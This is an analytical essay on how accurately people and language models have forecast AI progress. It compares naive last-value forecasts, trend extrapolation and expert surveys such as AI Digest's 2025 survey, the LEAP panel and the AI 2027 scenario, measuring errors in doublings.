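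That comparison pools AI with energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, so it is poor support for using last-value forecasts in AI. For the AI outcomes in the table, a forecast of no change was clearly bad. It would have meant about 50% on MATH even after Minerva, when the record was 69.6% by the following June, and no gold result at the Olympiad. It is harder to judge how the trend algorithm would have done on AI alone, because the trend in a record with one huge jump, like MATH's, is very different depending on whether it is calculated before or after the jump.

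Forecasters made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the two groups' forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million, which were five and six doublings too high. It is therefore safe to forecast fast growth only for quantities that have already been measured growing fast.

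### The AI Digest survey on 2025

The survey that Epoch AI describes, run by the website AI Digest, covered a single year and asked mostly about numbers. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the exact questions and the background figures that respondents saw. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were therefore more optimistic about AI progress than most people.

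The table gives the results. Respondents added 80% ranges to their forecasts, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair and Cybench tests cybersecurity. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on both.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
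|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

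On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was much closer to the actual result than the last observed value given in the survey. The largest error in the median forecast was 20 points, on Cybench, where the last observed value was off by 47 points.

The overall median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups whose medians missed in opposite directions. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 24%, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 up to that point. Epoch AI puts the median before the announcement about 30 points too low and the median after it about 10 points too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it.

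For Cybench, the survey's starting value was out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% is 1.1 logits. The same rise from 45% would give 71%, so the old figure accounts for about two-fifths of the miss in logits. Epoch AI found two more reasons in respondents' written explanations. Some had not extended the trend at all, and others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

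Across the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the number of ranges suggests, because all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, which makes the 906 ranges closer to seven observations than to 906. The share for OSWorld may also be out of date, since Epoch AI revised that outcome upward after publishing its analysis. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome, so even people who gave ranges allowed for too little growth there.

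Some respondents overlooked the maximum possible score on RE-Bench and forecast more than 1.82, the average of the best achievable scores on its seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the outcome aren't fully comparable.

### The revenue miss in doublings

Revenue reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, so a forecast that repeated the last observed value, $4.7 billion, would have been too low by log₂(30.4/4.7) = 2.69 doublings. Of that error, 0.45 doublings arose because that value was out of date, as revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The other 2.25 came from growth during 2025. The median forecast, $16 billion, was too low by 0.93 doublings.

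The respondents predicted the growth rate more accurately than their forecast suggests. The median forecast implied growth from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the true starting figure gives $21.8 billion, which is only 0.48 doublings too low, so nearly half of the median forecast's error came from the starting value.

The survey's background text contained enough history for a simple growth-rate forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, doubling every 6.8 months. Sixteen more months of growth at that rate gives $18.4 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and the same method gives $6.3 billion a year later. The text gave only one figure for xAI, $0.1 billion, so the simplest forecast leaves it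 unchanged.

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Last value in the survey | $4.7 billion | 2.69 |
| True value at the end of 2024 | $6.4 billion | 2.25 |
| Median forecast | $16 billion | 0.93 |
| Median's growth from the true value | $21.8 billion | 0.48 |
| Each company's growth extended | $24.8 billion | 0.29 |

Some forecasters may have used the right growth rate for OpenAI but forgotten that the $4.7 billion figure dated from August, and so extended it for twelve months instead of sixteen. That would multiply revenue by 3.4 and give $16 billion, the median answer. This doesn't prove that many people made that mistake. Epoch AI reports that many of the written explanations assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and the survey also quoted OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025, which may have led some people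 to give lower forecasts.

Another possible explanation is that people confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she says she misread the question and the companies' total revenue for 2025 came very close to her number. But she had made the forecast by multiplying the annualized figure in the survey, so the confusion probably didn't affect it. Of the respondents' 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

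### The LEAP panel's forecasts from 2025

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, a broader group, were lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of answers from 339 experts. The median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030. According to Todd, whose own forecast for 2030 was 97%, the score of 94% in September 2026 came more than three years early.

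Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, rose even faster. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts for the hardest level as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

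A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the score came from only 15 problems. When the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve 20% of such problems has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten such models tried independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is 83%. The record on a small test can therefore rise through luck alone, and a forecaster should raise the forecast to allow for that. But Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems out of 15 if the set was the same size. Ten models with a 20% success rate would have only about a 4% chance of reaching that score, so luck can't explain most of the rise.

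The panel also worked with an outdated figure for the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. Murphy and colleagues showed respondents 2%, from an early version of a study, but the researchers who ran that study later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%. The middle of that range, 4.1%, is about one doubling above the original figure. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure they were shown and 4.4 times the revised one. Todd reports that most of the panel expected 4% by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%, about half a doubling higher.

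Todd reports that the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. The panel's spring 2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was also too low.

One of the panel's worst forecasts was the probability that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each. In late summer 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Many of the sceptical panelists argued from the past rate of one solution in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of a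 solution is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures are very close to the experts' medians. So for the next five years, the typical expert expected AI to contribute to solutions about as often as human mathematicians had solved the problems on their own, which amounts to a last-value forecast for a rate.

Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI researchers did somewhat better. He says only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

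His evidence is strong on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but it probably makes the errors look more one-sided than they are. Many of the questions he scores don't resolve until the end of 2026 or later. Because a record can only rise, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. An early review will therefore find the low forecasts first. Surveys whose questions have all resolved, such as AI Digest's for 2025, don't have this problem, and their errors are more mixed.

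### The scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave many dated numbers and predicted much faster progress than most forecasters expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, graded its numbers for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They measured the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. A pace of 50% would mean that six months of predicted progress took a year.

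Their overall result in February 2026 was about 65%. They raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%.

A pace translates easily into an error in doublings. If the scenario expected n doublings by some date and reality moved at a fraction p of its pace, the forecast was too high by

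(1 − p) × n

doublings. With three expected doublings, a pace of 65% means an error of about one doubling, and a pace of 75% means an error of 0.75. A last-value forecast would have been too low by p × n, which is about two doublings in both cases. Even a scenario that ran clearly too fast was therefore a much better guide than no growth for the quantities that moved at its average pace.

The scenario's individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. By September 2026, its revenue forecast was further below the actual figure. Todd compares the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company with about $65 billion for Anthropic,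 a miss of 0.8 doublings. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, but the scenario had expected this in June.

The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The horizon moved at 66% of the pace expected from the graph that the authors first published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace expected from a central trajectory of their model. The authors now think they set the starting value for AI's speed-up of AI research too high in early 2025, which explains most of the shortfall in that forecast.

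Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published the numbers behind the grades, and the results were unfavorable to them. Todd adds that the scenario described the path they thought most likely, not their median forecast. Their median dates for the main milestones were later, so they expected part of the gap between the scenario and reality.

### Last value, growth rate and human forecast

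Few published forecasts allow a full comparison, because many benchmarks were too new to have a trend when people forecast them. The table shows four that do, with errors, measured in doublings, in parentheses. Two resolve on 31 December 2026, so their errors are provisional. The human forecasts are the survey's medians for 2025 and Cotra's medians for 2026.

| Quantity | Last value | Growth extended | Human forecast | Outcome or latest value |
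|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' revenue, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion (2.7) | $24.8 billion (0.3) | $16 billion (0.9) | $30.4 billion |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.61 (0.9) | 1.38 (−0.3) | 1.1 (0.0) | 1.13 |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 5 hours (3.0) | 16 hours (1.3) or 37 hours (0.1) | 24 hours (0.7) | about 40 hours on 20 November |
| Laboratories' revenue, end of 2026 | $30.5 billion (1.9) | $145 billion (−0.3) | $110 billion (0.1) | about $115 billion in the autumn |

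The last value was the worst forecast in every row. Growth rates and human judgment are harder to rank, because the growth-rate forecast was clearly better for revenue in 2025 but the survey's median was better for RE-Bench. For the time horizon, which one was better depends on whether the growth-rate forecast uses the old seven-month doubling time or the four-month one that METR had suggested for 2024.

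The RE-Bench row uses a straight line because the score has a maximum. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart in 2024, scored 0.39 and 0.61. Extending the line through those scores to the end of 2025 gives 1.38. A constant growth rate would have given 2.9, well above the maximum.

The last row is the least certain. It adds OpenAI's $50 billion for November to Anthropic's $65 billion for September, though Anthropic may have grown a great deal since then. It also leaves out xAI and mixes the narrow and broad definitions of revenue. Cotra described her $110 billion forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion, close to the growth-rate forecast.

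Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index had a quarter of the error of the last observed value, but it was a trend forecast, so it doesn't show how much her judgment added to the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute had similar success with a straight line on ForecastBench, its test of how well language models predict events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the past rate of improvement and estimated that the models could match superforecasters in about a year. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they probably had, although the margins of error still overlap.

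AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, asked about benchmark scores, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion. Its results can't be added to this comparison until the end of the year.

### Where people forecast too much

Several forecasts that were too high followed a sudden jump. After o3's result on FrontierMath, forecasters expected the fast gains to continue. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7% when 15 people had answered, 25 points above the outcome. The latest estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. Epoch AI's analyst also expected a score clearly above 50% and considered 75% reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks he read too much into o3's result and that the difficulty levels don't match how hard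 the problems are for AI.

*AI 2027* and the survey's respondents both misjudged progress on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Some of them argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and that laboratories work hard on this test. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and has no good explanation for the shortfall. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since different models have together solved 87% of the problems. A forecast that repeated the starting value, o3's 71.7%, would have missed by nine points, and the median missed by seven, so forecasting growth improved accuracy very little here.

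People who expect fast progress made some of these mistakes too. Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer finished tenth but did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench. All three forecast too much progress on those benchmarks. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading laboratories at the end of 2026 is about twice the $115 billion in the table and may also be too high.

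The survey's respondents overestimated public concern more than any other quantity. Their median forecast was that the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem would rise from about 0.45% to 2%, but it reached only 0.625%. The forecast was 1.7 doublings too high, while the last observed value was only half a doubling too low. Some respondents expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the share up quickly. But the monthly polls for 2024 showed no upward trend, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number.

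## Does believing that AI progress is fast make a number more accurate?

Most published forecasts of AI progress have been too low, and people in psychology experiments also underestimate steep growth. A general belief that AI is moving fast might therefore help just by raising forecasts. Todd's ranking of forecasters fits this idea, since the groups that expected more from AI were generally more accurate over the past 18 months.

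The opposing view is that believing AI progress is fast does not help forecast a particular quantity until the forecaster turns that belief into a growth rate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits the good record of some AI forecasters to "taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". Such graphs have a logarithmic vertical scale. If Nardo is right, these forecasters did well because they measured the growth and trusted the result, which someone with no opinion about AI could also do.

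A belief that sounds bold can imply slower growth than the recent trend. For example, someone may expect that by the end of 2028 an AI will complete tasks that take a person a month. From a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, that requires only about two doublings in 25 months, or roughly one a year. This is less than a third of METR's latest rate, so averaging the belief into a forecast based on that rate would lower the forecast.

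### Combining a belief with past data

Once the belief is expressed as a growth rate, the forecaster can average it with the rate from past data. The more certain rate should get more weight. Each rate's usual weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate.

Suppose past data give 2 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.5, and the belief is 3 doublings a year with a standard error of 1. The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 for the data and 1/1² = 1 for the belief, so

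combined rate = (4 × 2 + 1 × 3) / (4 + 1) = 2.2 doublings a year.

The belief adds 0.2 doublings to a one-year forecast, which raises it by about 15%.

If the forecaster has also been treating a four-month-old figure as today's, correcting that raises the forecast by about 66%, because a quantity that doubles 2.2 times a year grows by 0.73 doublings in four months. That correction is the same size for every resolution date, but the belief has less effect the sooner the question resolves. For a question that resolves in three months, the belief adds less than 4%. The belief would matter as much as the old figure only in a forecast more than three and a half years ahead.

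The gain in accuracy is smaller still. Averaging in the belief reduces the standard error of the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.45. But the outcome also depends on random movements, which amount to about 1.35 doublings a year in METR's series. With these included, the typical error of a one-year forecast falls only from 1.44 doublings to 1.42, about 1%. Replacing the four-month-old figure reduces that error by 11%. So the effect of even a well-founded belief may be almost impossible to detect in forecasters' scores.

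### Short histories and recent breaks

The belief deserves more weight when there is less data. About seven years of steady growth, with as much noise as METR's series, would give a forecaster a standard error of 0.5. The table varies only the length of the history, holding the data's rate at 2 doublings a year and the belief at 3.

| Years of steady data | Standard error of the data's rate | Combined rate | Effect on a one-year forecast | Reduction in typical error |
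|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.65 | +56% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.48 | +39% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 2.31 | +24% | 3% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 2.21 | +15% | 1% |

A forecaster with seven years of data can be back in the top row if the trend has just changed, because the older data no longer show the current rate. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which may be such a change. METR also guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is a reason to expect more acceleration, and a forecaster couldn't learn it from a line through past time horizons.

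In that case, however, the measurement came first and changed people's beliefs. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, still gave only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a laboratory's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027. They calculate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although most of the scenario's numbers had been running late. The same group had therefore overestimated progress on many measured quantities while underestimating this acceleration.

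When an event has no precedent, forecasters may have little to go on except their general expectations about AI progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result still awaits formal validation. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this, in July 2025. However, a single success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of skill, and Todd's own forecast was too low even though he believed in fast progress. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A stronger general belief in AI progress would not necessarily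 have changed that specific judgment about mathematics.

The belief's standard error is hard to choose. People tend to express their general view of AI as a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and such dates may contain little information about current growth. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047, but leave open whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. A belief that comes from habit should have a very large standard error. If the standard error in the original example were 3 instead of 1, the belief would raise the one-year forecast by only 2%.

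### Counting the same evidence twice

The weighted average assumes that the errors in the data's rate and in the belief are independent. Often they aren't, because many people came to believe in fast AI progress by looking at METR's chart. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, and the standard errors are s for the data and b for the belief, the best weight for the belief is

(s² − ρsb) / (s² + b² − 2ρsb).

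With s = 0.5 and b = 1, the weight is 20% when the errors are independent, 12.5% when their correlation is 0.25, and zero when it is 0.5. The correlation is 0.5 when someone takes the growth rate from the same data and then adds unrelated errors of their own. In that case, the whole difference between 2 and 3 doublings a year is noise, and averaging it in makes the forecast worse.

Forecasters can mistakenly apply a correction for poor intuition to a forecast that did not rely on intuition. Suppose a forecaster knows that they usually guess only half the number of doublings that occur. For a quantity that will double twice, they would guess one doubling and correct it to two. But if they calculate two doublings from past data and then apply the same correction, they get four doublings, and their forecast is four times too high.

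### FrontierMath forecasts before and after o3

A surprising new model can lead people to the same kind of double counting, because it raises the starting value and also makes them expect faster growth. OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey for 2025 was still open, so the survey's FrontierMath forecasts show how people responded. The table compares the median forecasts, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, with the outcome of 40.7%.

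| | Before o3 | After o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reported score | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | about 11% | about 51% |
| Expected rise, in logits | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Actual rise from that score, in logits | 3.5 | 0.8 |

People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts than people who answered before it because they started from 24% instead of 2%. Measured in logits, they expected a smaller further rise than the earlier group, so their higher forecasts don't reflect a new belief in fast progress. If they had expected the earlier group's rise of 1.8 logits from the new starting value, their median would have been about 66%, or 25 points too high.

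Epoch AI describes the later forecasts as a slight overreaction to o3. Most of their remaining error may also be due to the starting value. The 24% came from OpenAI, but the final result came from Epoch AI's own test, on which o3 scored 18.7%. A rise of 1.2 logits from 18.7% gives about 43%, two points above the outcome.

Different people answered before and after the announcement, so this isn't a controlled experiment, and the medians here are approximate. Binksmith and colleagues also report that forecasts became generally more bullish after o3, so some respondents may have expected faster growth on other benchmarks. For FrontierMath, however, the better starting value can explain the whole improvement.

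### Early and late timelines

Respondents to the same survey also said when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who expected this by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they did not score better.

| Expected date | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Higher scores are better, so people with later dates did slightly better on the AI research benchmarks. Epoch AI gives a p-value of 0.39, which means that if the groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time. This implies a standard error of roughly 0.085 for the difference between the means, so the results are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 0.09 for the early group to an advantage of about 0.24 for the late group. Individual scores ranged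 from around −6 to 2, so a difference at either end of that interval would still be small.

The lack of an advantage makes sense, because the median forecasts had been too low on some benchmarks and too high on others, so raising them all would have helped in some cases and hurt in others. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate for revenue, but revenue wasn't part of these scores.

The survey's "late" group also contains few real sceptics, because 90% of respondents thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2040. If many respondents had expected AI to stall, the early group might well have looked better by comparison.

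Someone's forecast date for human-level AI is also only a rough guide to how fast they expect benchmark scores to rise. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two people with such views could agree on next year's FrontierMath score and still disagree by decades about when AI will take over most work.

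The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also showed little connection between beliefs about the pace of AI progress and near-term forecasts. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success nine years sooner than the median member of the public did. Yet the two groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were only 0.2 doublings apart. The panel's outdated starting value made about five times as much difference.

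Superforecasters on the panel had also become more impressed with AI in general. In summer 2025, when asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, they most often chose "technology of the decade", a level that includes credit cards. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century", alongside electricity. But the typical superforecaster's time-horizon forecast still implied roughly the old seven-month doubling time, not the faster growth rate that METR had already published.

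### Beliefs about risk in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to examine whether accuracy was related to a different belief, about the size of various risks by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-term questions and compared the groups' median risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

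Beliefs about the pace of AI may still matter despite this result. Someone can expect very fast progress but little danger because they think developers will keep control of their systems, or expect slow progress and still consider the eventual danger large. The accuracy scores also covered many questions outside AI, which would have diluted any advantage on AI questions.

The tournament also shows that people can disagree widely about AGI and still make similar forecasts of measurable growth. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. But their answers implied fairly similar growth in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a range of 0.15 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year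 for experts (a factor of 1.4 to 1.7) and 0.09 to 0.2 for superforecasters (a factor of 1.2 to 1.6). Epoch AI's range was a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 a year, so both groups' forecasts may have been too low.

### Did fast growth simply reward higher numbers?

The best evidence that expecting fast AI progress improves forecasts also comes from this tournament. Experts correctly expected more progress than superforecasters did, and the average probability they gave the four AI outcomes was about two and a half times as high.

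However, one group can win this kind of comparison without knowing anything about the individual quantities. Suppose one forecaster always predicts three doublings and another always predicts two. The first will be closer whenever the outcome is above 2.5 doublings. If better training methods make most AI quantities grow faster at once, the first forecaster will win on twenty questions for the same reason as on one. In a slower period, the second would win just as consistently.

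The climate questions come close to testing this, because the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Progress was slow, and the experts did worse. Their forecast for the cost of renewable hydrogen was 1.1 doublings too low, compared with 0.7 for superforecasters, and their forecast for carbon capture was 5.9 doublings too high, compared with 5.0. The climate and AI experts were different people, so this doesn't show that any individual is always optimistic. But it fits the idea that the more optimistic group is more accurate when growth is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

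*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress on early benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU even more than professional forecasters did. It adds that in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release, machine-learning experts thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay. Such misses, by several groups over several years, are good evidence that people generally guess too low. Someone who relied on intuition during those years would probably have made better forecasts with a stronger belief in AI progress.

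But a general belief doesn't tell a forecaster which quantity will grow, as two questions from AI Digest's survey show.

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Growth the median respondent expected | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' annualized revenue | 3.4-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem | 4.4-fold | 1.4-fold |

Respondents expected public concern to grow faster than revenue from the values shown in the survey, but revenue grew much faster. A stronger belief that AI was about to transform society would probably have raised both forecasts, making the one for revenue more accurate and the one for public concern less accurate. Revenue had been growing several-fold a year, while polls showed no upward trend in public concern, so a forecaster who looked at both histories would have ranked their growth correctly.

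Respondents also judged some AI risks better than others. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. Many respondents had doubted that AI models could give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons. They made this mistake even though they were generally optimistic about AI capabilities.

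Nardo finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and anticipated chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning. It also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, neither of which happened as described. Kokotajlo's belief in fast AI progress therefore accompanied good forecasts of technical trends but poor ones of politics and culture. Most of these predictions were not numbers, and another reader might grade them differently, but the pattern matches the survey's results on public concern.

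Even for technical progress, more bullish forecasts are more accurate only up to a point. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* had predicted too much progress overall. Todd calls the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic, but he says that what they expected in six months took six to 18, a range that covers everything from perfect forecasts to very poor ones. If a leader predicts three doublings in six months and they take 18, only one has happened after six months. The prediction is two doublings too high, whereas repeating the last value would have been only one doubling too low.

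Todd's record shows that a forecaster who believes AI progress is fast can still turn that belief into a number that is too low. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his forecasts were well above the panel's average. Yet he predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, and the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames his early misses on averaging an old growth rate with a newer one and on misreading low benchmark scores, which are both errors in calculation.

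A better test would follow the same people over many questions and separate the growth they expect from the starting value they use. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify its panel's most accurate forecasters and examine what else they believe. Sarma and colleagues also see the panel's repeated surveys as a way to learn which experts respond best to new evidence. But comparing the panel's main groups on the 2026 time-horizon question will reveal little, because their medians are so close together. If the outcome were six hours, every group's median would be between 0.8 and 1 doubling too low.

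## Do language models stay too close to the last value they know?

A language model that can't search the web has a longer forecast gap than a person who reads today's news. Its latest value for any quantity comes from its training data, which end at the training cutoff, some months before release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers state with measured ones. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 and released the model that May, so its newest data were already four months old at release, and people keep using a model long after that.

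Training data also contain relatively little about the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. Claude Sonnet 4 has a measured partial cutoff as early as February 2023 and a final one in December 2024. Models can't reliably correct for this, because they often get their own cutoff wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, eight months before the measured date, and xAI's Grok 4 gave October 2023, fifteen months before its own measured date.

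### Nine months in doublings

Suppose a model's data end nine months before someone asks it a question, and the question resolves three months later. The question is about a time horizon that was 5 hours when the data ended and doubles every four months. By the day the question is asked, the time horizon has doubled 2.25 times, to about 24 hours, and it reaches 40 hours when the question resolves.

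| Forecast | Starting value | Growth added | Result | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repeats its last value | 5 hours | none | 5 hours | 3 |
| Model adds growth from the day of the question | 5 hours | 3 months | 8.4 hours | 2.25 |
| Person repeats today's value | 24 hours | none | 24 hours | 0.75 |
| Model adds growth from the date of its value | 5 hours | 12 months | 40 hours | 0 |

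In the second row, the model uses the right growth rate but still does worse than a person who ignores growth. The simplest remedy is to give the model the latest value, its date and today's date.

A wrong growth rate also causes a larger error when the model starts from an old value. If it assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is four, its forecast from the old value would be 1.3 doublings too low, compared with 0.3 for a forecast from today's value.

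Search can close most of the gap if it finds a current figure. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that without search, leading models barely beat a forecast that always gives the base rate, the share of questions that resolve yes. The study pools questions from weeks and months after each cutoff, so it doesn't show how much accuracy falls with each extra month.

Models may forecast worse when they misremember similar past outcomes than when they remember nothing. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, graded four models' memories of 1,300 past prediction-market questions, then looked at their forecasts on similar questions. Forecasts were much worse where the models had recalled similar past outcomes wrongly, and only slightly worse where they had recalled nothing. This is a correlation, and thin training data on a topic could cause both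 the wrong memories and the poor forecasts. Still, the finding is another reason to give the model the starting value instead of relying on its memory.

Memory also spoils hindcasts, which test a model on past values. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) shows that telling a model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. The paper uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their training cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. A hindcast with a language model is therefore a fair test only for outcomes after the model's training cutoff.

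### Series without a trend

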